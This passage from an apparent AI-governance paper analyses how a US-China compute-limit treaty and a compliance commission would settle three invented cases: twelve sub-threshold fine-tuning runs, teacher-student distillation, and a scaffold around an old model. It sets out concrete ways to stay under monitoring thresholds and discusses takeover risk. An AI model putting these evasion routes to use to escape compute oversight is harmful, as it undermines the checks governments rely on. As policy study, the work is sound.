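FLOP, which is 8 percent more than the draft allows for post-training.

The laboratory would not need a large data centre for this. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the sixteen H100 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites would finish each run in about six and a half days and all twelve runs in about 79 days. The cap on unmonitored chips therefore protects the post-training limit much less well than it protects the ban on large training runs.

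Suppose a former employee tells a foreign government about the runs, and that government sends a notice under Article XI. On the fifth day, the laboratory's government hands over the logs of all twelve runs and replies that each was legal. The two governments now agree on what happened, so the only question left is whether the rules count the twelve runs as one.

The wording favours the laboratory. The draft defines a training run as a computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and each of the twelve processes started, finished and produced a complete model. Article IV lets anyone conduct runs below the monitoring limit without oversight. The laboratory's government could also point to Article V, which forbids parties from splitting a cluster of chips to avoid monitoring. The draft has no such rule for training runs, so a lawyer could argue that the drafters meant to allow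 splitting them.

The complaining government would rely on the definition's examples, which include large-scale hyperparameter searches (training many versions of a model to find the best settings) and curriculum training (changing the training material from stage to stage). If a search made up of many short runs counts as one training run, twelve stages of fine-tuning could count as one too. Article VIII also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The laboratory might reply that it had done no such research and had only split an ordinary method into small runs, but it would still have to explain why every run stopped just short of the limit.

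The complaint fits the purpose of the limit better, since a developer could otherwise avoid the limit indefinitely by stopping and restarting. But the complaint would succeed only if each run had built on the previous one. Twelve runs on separate copies of the original model would have produced twelve slightly different models, none with more than $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP of further training. As in the 9M729 case, the accuser would have to prove that separate events were linked.

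The proof should be easier for a model if the laboratory kept its saved versions. The technical staff could check that the fifth run started with exactly the parameters the fourth produced. They could also repeat part of a run and compare the results, a method Article VII already lists for declared data centres. But the draft does not require a laboratory to keep such records for runs below the monitoring limit.

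A counting rule based on descent could close the gap. To find a model's total, the parties would add up the post-training of every earlier version it came from:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n$$

where $C_1$ to $C_n$ are the FLOP used in each run that led to the model. Under this rule, the laboratory would have to seek approval before its second run, which would bring the total to $1.8 \times 10^{22}$. After eleven runs the total would be $9.9 \times 10^{22}$, still below the ban, and the twelfth run would break it.

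Adding up all training on the same original model would not work, because thousands of strangers may be fine-tuning a popular open model at the same time. Their work doesn't accumulate in any one version unless somebody combines the results, which developers can do by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models, a technique called merging. The rule would therefore have to count the training of all the models that went into a merged model. Otherwise, a laboratory could get around the rule by training twelve copies side by side and merging them.

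A developer might also break the ban unknowingly by downloading a model that had already received $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of post-training and adding another $6 \times 10^{21}$. A public register of models and their total post-training compute would help, though small developers would probably forget to update it.

An agreed statement would normally apply only to future conduct, so the laboratory would keep its finished model. The parties could ask it to delete the twelfth version and go back to the eleventh. The laboratory's government could accept this mild remedy without admitting a breach, much as the United States shrank its shelters over Minuteman silos while maintaining that it had always complied. A finding of violation would be far more serious, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An 8 percent overrun under a disputed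 counting rule is weak evidence of that aim.

### A student and its teacher

In the second invented case, a company trains a student model with 8 billion parameters from scratch, using 50 billion tokens of answers from a stronger teacher. By the usual rule of thumb for training, this takes

$$6ND = 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{10}) = 2.4 \times 10^{21}$$

FLOP, about a quarter of the monitoring limit.

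The 6 in this formula covers two kinds of work. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. A model that is only answering questions does just the first part, so inference takes about $2ND$. Here $N$ is the number of active parameters, since many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, its answers take

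$$2ND = 2 \times (1 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{10}) = 1 \times 10^{22}$$

This FLOP estimate leaves out reading the questions and some extra work on long texts, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Even without that work, the teacher does about four times as much computing as the student's training takes.

The legal result depends on how much of this the parties count. For the last row of this table, we assume that the teacher itself trained on 10 trillion tokens.

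| What counts toward the student's total | FLOP | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | No report needed |
| The same, plus the teacher's answers | $1.24 \times 10^{22}$ | Report, approval and monitoring |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | about $6 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned |

Suppose the company publishes the student along with these figures, and another government complains. The facts are then agreed, and the dispute is again over the rule. The text favours the company. Producing the answers is not a training run, because the teacher's parameters do not change while it answers questions. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data generation, but Article IV, which sets the limits, does not use the defined phrase.

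There is still a good reason to count the computing used to generate the teacher's answers. It makes up most of the computing needed to create the student, and if it isn't counted, developers can move most of their computing out of training and into producing data. The European Union's guidelines already count the generation of synthetic training data.

The company could object that the student can do nothing the teacher couldn't, and that the agreement lets people use the teacher. The objection is serious if the limits exist only to stop new abilities. But distillation also makes existing abilities much cheaper to use. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a single high-end graphics card in a home computer. An ability that once needed a server full of AI chips could then spread to places that no inspector visits.

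Counting the teacher's own training would go too far. It would ban almost every student of a large model, including students much weaker than models already in use, and it would count the same training run again for each student. The middle option is the most sensible but the hardest to check.

However, developers often generate several answers to a question and keep only the best. If the company kept one answer in four, the teacher produced 200 billion tokens, using $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Inspectors could not tell this from the finished student. The best evidence would be the records of whoever ran the teacher. If the teacher ran in a declared data centre, the technical staff could compare those records with the workloads the centre had reported. But the company may have bought the answers from a provider in another country, which saw only a customer asking many questions. Fifty billion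 tokens of text take up roughly 200 gigabytes, so the company could also have carried the answers across the border on a portable drive. The complaining government might therefore have to send notices to two governments, one with the student and one with the teacher.

The draft makes the evidence harder to get in another way. A developer has to give the technical staff access to its training data only if the run is above the monitoring limit, but in this case nobody can tell whether it was without knowing where the data came from.

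An agreed statement could add to a student's total the computing used for every answer its developer generated or ordered for training, including discarded ones. For AI-generated text that the developer merely collected from the web, the parties could use tests of share and quantity like those for PFIB. If several students used the same answers, the full amount of computing would have to count toward each one's total. Otherwise a developer could train ten students, assign a tenth of the teacher's computing to each, and report a total of $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for each.

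Even with the answers included, the company would have failed to file a report and get an approval, but it would have been far from breaking the ban. It could hand over its data and let the technical staff test the student model, and the Council would not need to treat the case as a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

### A better scaffold around an old model

In the third invented case, a laboratory changes no parameters. It takes an old model with 100 billion active parameters and writes software that runs a thousand copies of it together. The copies share a memory, divide up a research problem and check each other's work. The laboratory announces that the system can finish engineering projects that the model could not manage alone. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second for thirty days, the system produces about 130 billion tokens, which takes about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.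 A training run of that size would need approval, but this is all inference, so the system's training total is zero.

Another government complains, and the laboratory's government confirms everything the complaint alleges. The draft's limits on training plainly do not apply, so the complaint has to rest on Article VIII, which restricts research. The first item on its list of restricted research is improving "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", whereas a scaffold is a method for running one. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

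Yet in their notes on the same article, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in the algorithms used for inference. The notes are broader than the rule they explain. The complaining government could cite them and add that the article's opening paragraph refers more generally to research that would materially advance toward superintelligence, and that the list only gives examples. The other side would reply that the same paragraph restricts "only" such research, and that the drafters could have written "training or running". Sidney Graybeal's answer about the SS-19, that an explanation of an agreement cannot change its wording, also applies here.

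Two test results from September 2026 give some idea of how much this gap could matter. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It ran the model in two harnesses, another word for scaffolds. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

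| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the same model, the best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and the cost fell from $26,000 to about $19,000. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. A limit on inference computing would therefore not have stopped this improvement.

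An earlier experiment, in July, had shown the same effect on a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company turned on two settings, one that retains reasoning and one that compacts long conversations. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra are consistent with it.

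These scores do not show that a scaffold can make an old model dangerous. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the standard harness may have hidden an ability that training had already created. That would still be a problem for regulators, because a model that looked harmless when they tested it in a plain harness could do much more in a better one.

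Governments could also misread such scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. This is still a large increase, but a government that complained about a sudden advance based on the first comparison would overstate how large it was.

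Tests could help the parties decide whether Article VIII should cover the laboratory's system, though more facts about the system would not settle whether it already does. The technical staff would run the old model on the same tasks with and without the scaffold, using the same amount of computing each time to separate the effect of the software from that of extra computing. But Article XIII lets the staff require tests only for models that developers create through declared training under the agreement. An old model in a new scaffold falls outside this power too, even though the notes on that article mention that a new prompting method might make an old AI perform much better.

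The draft's Research Controls division, part of the technical staff, could close the gap because it can interpret and modify the categories of restricted research, subject to the usual veto. It can also answer researchers' questions, so a laboratory could ask about a planned scaffold before building it. The draft has no similar service for a laboratory that is unsure whether its fine-tuning runs count as a single run. Extending the testing power to old models would probably be easier to justify than extending the research ban, since a test does not stop anyone from using the software.

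Writing a good ban would be much harder. If the division simply added "or running" to the rule, it could cover a lot of ordinary software that uses AI. The draft's plan for policing research depends on having few people to watch. Scher and colleagues think that the researchers critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of those could write a scaffold. A better rule would cover only general-purpose scaffolds that raise a model's results on an agreed set of tests by more than an agreed margin. The parties would have to choose and update the tests, and a laboratory might not know whether the rule covered its scaffold until it had built it.

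Sometimes there may be no laboratory to question. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own tools for each game, including planners and search programs. If a model improves its own scaffold while working on a permitted task, its user has arguably done no research. A rule based on what researchers do might therefore miss this case, though one based on the resulting ability would cover it.

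A scaffolding case can also become a case of fine-tuning and distillation. If the laboratory saved the system's best work and trained the old model on it, that training would count as post-training, and the thousand copies would have been producing training data. The parties would then need the rules for both successive training runs and generated answers.

No ruling would help much if existing models became dangerous to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime based on the MIRI draft, assumes that people may keep running existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once that stopped being true, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues likewise accept that their framework focuses on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

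### A run that ends before the reply

The time a training run takes is its size divided by the speed of the cluster:

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times p \times u}$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ the top speed of each and $u$ the share of that speed the run achieves. An H100 performs up to $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in the standard 16-bit format. With 10,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation, $10^{23}$ FLOP takes about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours.

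| Cluster | Time to reach $10^{23}$ FLOP | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Short runs on very large clusters would probably be less efficient than this, but 8-bit arithmetic could make them faster. Either way, a developer with 10,000 chips could start an undeclared run at the post-training limit and finish it more than a day before its government had to acknowledge a complaint. A longer run could pass the limit for new models before the explanation was due. A challenge inspection would also come too late, since the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

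A government that expected a dangerous run to end in seven hours would probably not wait five days for an explanation. The draft lets governments skip sanctions and other pressure in an emergency, and almost any suspected run this short could look like an emergency.

Prior approval removes much of this pressure for declared runs, because American and Chinese inspectors have to agree before the run begins. If they disagree about how to count the run, the chips do other work during the dispute. At Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, construction continued while the United States and the Soviet Union argued.

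Pause orders deal with surprises during an approved run. They can cover a whole class of runs, so a discovery at one laboratory can lead to a pause on the same method elsewhere. But the technical staff have to be watching, and they would not be watching a run that the developer never reported. A government that discovers a run above the limits must also report it and halt it until the technical staff approve. This duty helps little in a dispute like the one over the twelve runs, because the government denies that the limits apply.

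None of these powers would have stopped the developers in the three invented cases. The first two believed they were below the monitoring limit, and the third wasn't training anything. If the developers had used a declared data centre, the technical staff could have invoked Article VII, which requires AI hardware to be powered off when the staff can't be sure it is doing only permitted work. This comes closest to an interim halt, and it could stop inference as well as training. But it might also shut down services for thousands of unrelated customers, and either the United States or China could veto it.

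Some proposals would make such a halt almost immediate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes schemes in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and licences as options but leave them out of their requirements. A government could use such a switch to stop a short training run before it finished, even if the two sides still disagreed about the rule. But it could also use the switch to damage a rival's economy during a quarrel about something else. The necessary security does not exist yet, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal versions of such controls on chips are two to five years away.

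For short runs, putting a hold on the results may be more practical. A government that received a notice would have to make the developer preserve its logs, data and saved models, and stop the developer from releasing the disputed model or training it further. An innocent developer would lose about five days if the explanation was satisfactory. The hold would need its own time limit in case the Council deadlocked. It would also need a penalty for frivolous complaints, similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an accuser who abuses a challenge inspection may have to pay costs. The hold would matter most for a developer that planned to publish its model, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

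## Whether an AI agreement needs such a body, and of what kind

Somebody has to order holds on disputed models and decide when to lift them. An AI agreement could give both jobs to a compliance commission, but it could also rely on fixed limits, licences, arbitrators or the two governments' own judgement. The case for a commission depends on whether it would do better than these alternatives.

### The case for a commission

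The argument starts from the premise that the parties will disagree about what some of their terms mean. People who favour numerical limits already disagree about what to count. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposed treaties, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that some researchers would count only a model's first large training run towards a threshold, while others would include post-training and even the computing used to run the model. Drafters can settle this question in the text, but they are unlikely to foresee every such question. They may also fail to agree on those they do foresee, as the negotiators of 1972 failed to agree on a definition of a heavy missile.

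Methods will probably also keep changing after the parties sign. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think governments should revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. No legislature could ratify amendments that quickly, so the parties would need to delegate the power to make them.

Governments need a private place to ask questions, as supporters of a commission also argue, but embassies already provide one. The SCC had an advantage over embassies because the same specialists met at least twice a year, remembered earlier answers and could speak for their governments.

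The last premise, that without such a body suspicion leads to public accusation or force, is too strong as a prediction. Governments often keep their suspicions to themselves, and the SCC's discussion of the Krasnoyarsk radar, within months of its discovery, did not prevent a public quarrel. But a commission does give a government that would rather not accuse anyone another way to respond. That could matter a great deal under the MIRI draft, which allows force on "credible evidence".

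The first two premises show that someone must interpret and update the rules, though a technical agency might do that alone. The other two are reasons to involve the governments. None of the four shows that the agreement needs a council with the power to find violations.

### Objections to a commission

Commissions can be slow. The START commission took more than eleven years to settle how to measure a cover for warheads, while a large cluster can finish an illegal training run in hours. Much of that delay came from having no deadline. The head of the OPCW answered the question about frog toxin in about two weeks, without assembling 193 governments. An AI commission could likewise let its staff give a provisional interpretation of the rules within days, and keep its meetings for changing them. It would still be slow on questions that the governments had not decided.

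A commission in which two parties each hold a veto would also deadlock. This usually leaves the parties where they would have been without a commission, except that they have exchanged some facts. But one party can end up worse off if the other uses the talks as a reason for it to wait while continuing the disputed activity. A time limit on confidential talks would reduce that risk, because the complaining government could publish its case once the limit passed.

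A more practical difficulty is that most of the people who train large AI models work for companies. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* ("What a US-China AI safety channel must have"), a commentary by 李 and 赫德林 in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, points out that no US federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. A government in this position could hardly explain a training run at one of its own laboratories to a rival within five days.

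The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can solve this problem. Most chemical plants are private as well, and members pass national laws requiring the owners to declare their production and admit inspectors. The AI powers would need similar laws before their commission heard its first case.

Companies and governments would also worry that inspections could expose secrets. Someone who steals the drawings of a missile still needs factories to build it, but a description of a new training method may be most of what a competitor lacks. An AI laboratory therefore has a better reason than a missile plant to keep inspectors out. For fine-tuning and distillation, inspectors mainly need quantities, such as the number of operations in each run or the number of answers a developer requested from the teacher model. They can check these without learning why the method works. Disputes over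 scaffolding are harder because they depend on what the software does. Inspectors could run their tests inside the owner's data centre and take away only the scores, but a rival who saw even one score would learn something useful, that a better method exists.

Finally, a commission can weaken the rule it applies, as the START commission did when it accepted red paint as a difference between two missiles. Governments can also weaken a rule without a commission by ignoring a breach, but then nobody records what they have conceded or when the concession ends. One safeguard would be to let stricter readings take effect at once and delay looser ones until legislatures had seen them. But some readings are stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as one that counts a teacher model's answers towards the student model's total but exempts AI-generated text from the web.

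### If one violation could be final

These objections apply to missiles and chemicals too, but AI may differ more fundamentally. The missile treaties could survive a significant violation, whereas Scher and colleagues think an AI agreement could not. They accept that humanity would probably survive most of the dangers of AI, including mass unemployment, war and misuse by criminals. They are concerned about systems capable enough to take control from humans permanently, because nobody could correct that mistake. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

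Even if such a loss of control would be permanent, a single breach of the treaty might not cause it. That depends on how far the limit is from the danger. Scher and colleagues left a buffer between the two, so by their own account a laboratory that exceeds the post-training limit by 8 percent has probably not come close to superintelligence.

This buffer shrinks as algorithms improve. Suppose that with today's algorithms, a dangerous model would take $D$ FLOP to train, that the limit is $L$, and that better algorithms divide the FLOP needed by $g$ each year. The dangerous model comes within the limit after

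$$T = \frac{\ln(D/L)}{\ln g}$$

years. If $D$ is $10^{27}$, $L$ is $10^{24}$ and $g$ is 3, the buffer lasts a little over six years. If restrictions on research slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would last about seventeen. But if $D$ is only $10^{25}$, the two figures fall to about two years and under six. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so nobody can say which figure is right. An agreement of this kind would probably start with some tolerance for mistakes and lose it over time, unless the parties kept lowering the limit.

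It is also uncertain how quickly a violation would become a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues worry about AI systems that take over AI research and produce much more capable successors within months or a few years. On that timetable, an illegal run would start a process that other governments might still interrupt. But they might not notice it in time, and the developer could meanwhile copy the first model to many places.

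A government that fully accepts the premise should want the disputed activity to stop before the parties argue about it, because losing a few days matters little by comparison. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But the same arithmetic could justify bombing a data centre on a one-in-a-million suspicion, unless the attack itself carried a greater risk, as an attack on a nuclear power surely would.

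Accepting the premise therefore makes a commission more important, though the SCC would not be a good enough model. The commission would need a quick, peaceful way to stop a run, so that nobody had to choose between waiting and attacking. It would also need to clear innocent developers quickly. By Graybeal's account, only one of the fourteen questions before the SCC in the 1970s involved a clear violation. If AI cases were at all similar, most alarms would be false, and a government that used force in response to one would usually hit the wrong target.

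If the premise is wrong, an AI violation looks more like an illegal missile, in that it gives the violator an advantage the other side can try to match. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is roughly right, a government that discovered cheating early could resume its own work and limit the damage. A commission that only consults, and takes some months to do so, would then be adequate. Automatic halts would usually do more harm than good, and the parties could accept an occasional generous reading of the rules. They might reasonably ask whether they wanted such a low limit. A hold on publishing a disputed model would still make sense.

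The American and Chinese governments may not agree on how dangerous advanced AI is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended said that the Chinese side treated this as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A government with that suspicion would regard each emergency halt as another attempt to hold it back. Negotiators could make halts easier to accept by tying them to something measurable, such as the size of the overrun, so that the two sides could stop a model without first agreeing on how dangerous it was.

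### Seven ways to settle a case

The alternatives to an ordinary commission differ in how they would deal with the three invented cases.

| Arrangement | Twelve small runs on one model | A student and its teacher | A new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits with no interpreter | Settled only if the text adds runs together | Settled only if the text counts the teacher's answers | Outside a limit on training |
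| Each government judges alone | Possibly two verdicts | Two verdicts, perhaps with evidence in a third country | Possibly two verdicts |
| Prior licensing | Works if the licence covers the model's running total | Works if generating training data needs a licence | Works only if running the system needs a licence |
| Advance rulings on request | Works for developers who ask | Works for developers who ask | Works for developers who ask |
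| Expert panel on facts | Establishes whether the runs are linked | Estimates the teacher's computing | Measures the gain in ability |
| Arbitration | Decides what the text means now | Decides what the text means now | Decides what the text means now |
| Commission with an automatic halt | Stops further runs while it settles the rule | Keeps the student from release while it settles the rule | Can settle the rule, but a halt stops a running service |

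Fixed limits with no interpreter leave nobody for a powerful government to pressure, but every gap stays open until the parties amend the treaty. National judgement needs no new institution and would continue under any of the other arrangements, but a government's verdict on its rival does not bind the rival and usually does not persuade it.

Prior licensing moves the argument to before the training run, when there is least to lose by stopping. The parties then have to decide who must prove what. The researchers Miotti and Wasil, who propose their own treaty, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti, another researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. He points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily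 dangerous, since a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests designing tests whose results would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A strict reading of Miotti and Wasil's standard might therefore stop nearly everything, while Righetti's would let a developer proceed whenever the science was unsettled. A licence based only on a FLOP count avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover scaffolding.

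An advance ruling is an official answer to someone who asks before acting. Many tax authorities offer them. Such rulings are cheap and private, and they especially suit questions about scaffolding, where a developer may honestly not know whether the rule applies. They don't help with a developer who avoids asking because it expects to dislike the answer. A ruling would also have to bind both the US and Chinese governments, or a laboratory could follow one government's advice and still be accused of a violation by the other.

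An expert panel with no power to assign blame might be the easiest body for two rivals to accept. It could trace which earlier model a model was derived from, or estimate how many of the teacher model's answers a developer discarded. But in all three cases, the developer's side disclosed the main facts fairly readily, and the dispute was over the rule, which such a panel could not settle. To measure what a scaffold adds, the panel would also have to choose tests, and that choice could decide the result.

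Arbitrators could decide what the rule means, and their decision would bind both sides, but it is unlikely that both superpowers would accept this. Even if they did, arbitrators apply the text as it stands, and the wording of the MIRI draft favours the developer in all three cases. The arbitrators would probably rule correctly for the developer, and every other laboratory would learn from the ruling where the gap in the text is. They could not close that gap, because doing so requires the power to write a new rule.

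A commission could write that rule and use an automatic halt to keep the situation from changing while it worked. But rivals could use halts to harass a laboratory. If any complaint triggered a five-day halt, 73 complaints in a row would keep a laboratory idle for a year. Limiting each government to four halts a year against any one laboratory would cap the loss it could cause there at twenty days. Halts are poorly suited to a scaffold that already serves customers, since stopping it hurts them immediately and copies of the software may exist elsewhere.

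The parties can combine these options. Fixed limits with a good counting rule would settle most cases before anyone complained. A joint technical staff could give advance rulings and establish facts, so that the two governments could use the commission to change the rules. A short hold, with a limit on how often each side could use it, would protect the commission's work while imposing a moderate burden. This combination would be useful whether or not the irreversibility premise is true. Governments that accept the premise should add prior licensing and a faster power to stop training, while those that reject it could leave both out.

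### What other proposals provide

Most published plans for an AI treaty cover the limit in more detail than the disputes it would cause. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the threshold for regulation ranges from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference.

The lowest is in Miotti and Wasil's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*. It would make states regulate AI systems above $10^{21}$ FLOP and prohibit those above $10^{24}$. A conference in Geneva would review the higher threshold at least once a year. Parties would settle disputes by consultation, negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, in line with Article 33 of the United Nations Charter. The treaty sets no deadline for an answer and requires no halt while the parties talk. It obliges them to negotiate in good faith about a future agency that would verify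 compliance and adjust the thresholds, but leaves open whether that agency would also interpret the treaty's terms. Governments would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

The low threshold would still help with two of the three cases. Each of the twelve fine-tuning runs used nine times that threshold, and the student's training used more than twice as much, so both projects would have been under supervision from the start. The scaffold might come under a separate ban on human-level AI, which applies regardless of FLOP count. The parties would then have to agree whether a thousand copies of an old model, working together, had reached human level "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks".

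Another gap comes from the treaty's definition of FLOP as single-precision, or 32-bit, operations. Developers now do most large-scale training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer could argue that almost none of its operations counted. The drafters plainly did not mean this, and any competent commission would correct it quickly if both sides wanted to. Without a commission, the parties would have to settle it at a conference or by diplomatic note.

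Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold to continue if it passed rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. This is close to prior licensing, and professional testers of AI systems would make the decision. It also depends heavily on discretion. The American and Chinese institutes could study the same test results and disagree about what is acceptable, much as American agencies did over Soviet nuclear tests.

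Some plans would remove part of the problem by allowing only one developer to carry out training runs above a certain size. Bilge's proposed treaty, for example, would reserve training above $10^{23}$ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Governments would have fewer reasons to argue about each other's large runs, but they would still have to settle whether a series of small ones added up to $10^{23}$.

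Researchers have suggested a halt of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. After it ended, somebody would have to judge whether developers had met those conditions, so an agreement could need less interpretation during the halt than afterwards.

### What Washington and Beijing have set up

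The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development, so a commission would have no rule to interpret. Since September 2026 they have had two arrangements that could do some of a commission's work: a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced that they had agreed on these after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the announcements. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

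In November, the Taiwanese United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had confirmed the next session of their AI dialogue for the 27th. The first had taken place in the United States that month under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent had said earlier in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, and that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

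The September announcements did not define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He thought that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and that the two would then need technical staff to run the system and an agreed threshold for telling each other about them.

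Chinese commentators raised similar points. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November session to work out what counts as a major risk. It also wanted rules on which events a government must report, how quickly, and what should follow if it does not. A compliance commission would need to settle the same questions at the start, and it is encouraging that people on both sides are asking them.

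The leaders then added another undefined term, "major military actions". After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not carry out such actions autonomously and that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, without mentioning the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement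 is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In Shenzhen he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two countries are still quarrelling over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced processors, and Beijing objected.

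The American and Chinese armed forces have more practice at regular consultation. One working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and another met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These groups can meet while the two governments disagree about almost everything else, and an AI commission would need that ability most.

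There is also a precedent for building a commission out of an incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, a year before they limited any weapons, and the SCC later took charge of both subjects. Washington and Beijing could also start with incidents by giving the AI dialogue fixed meeting dates and a permanent group of engineers, and asking the engineers to agree on what counts as an incident. If the two governments ever negotiated a limit on training, they would already have people who had written a definition together and applied it to real cases.
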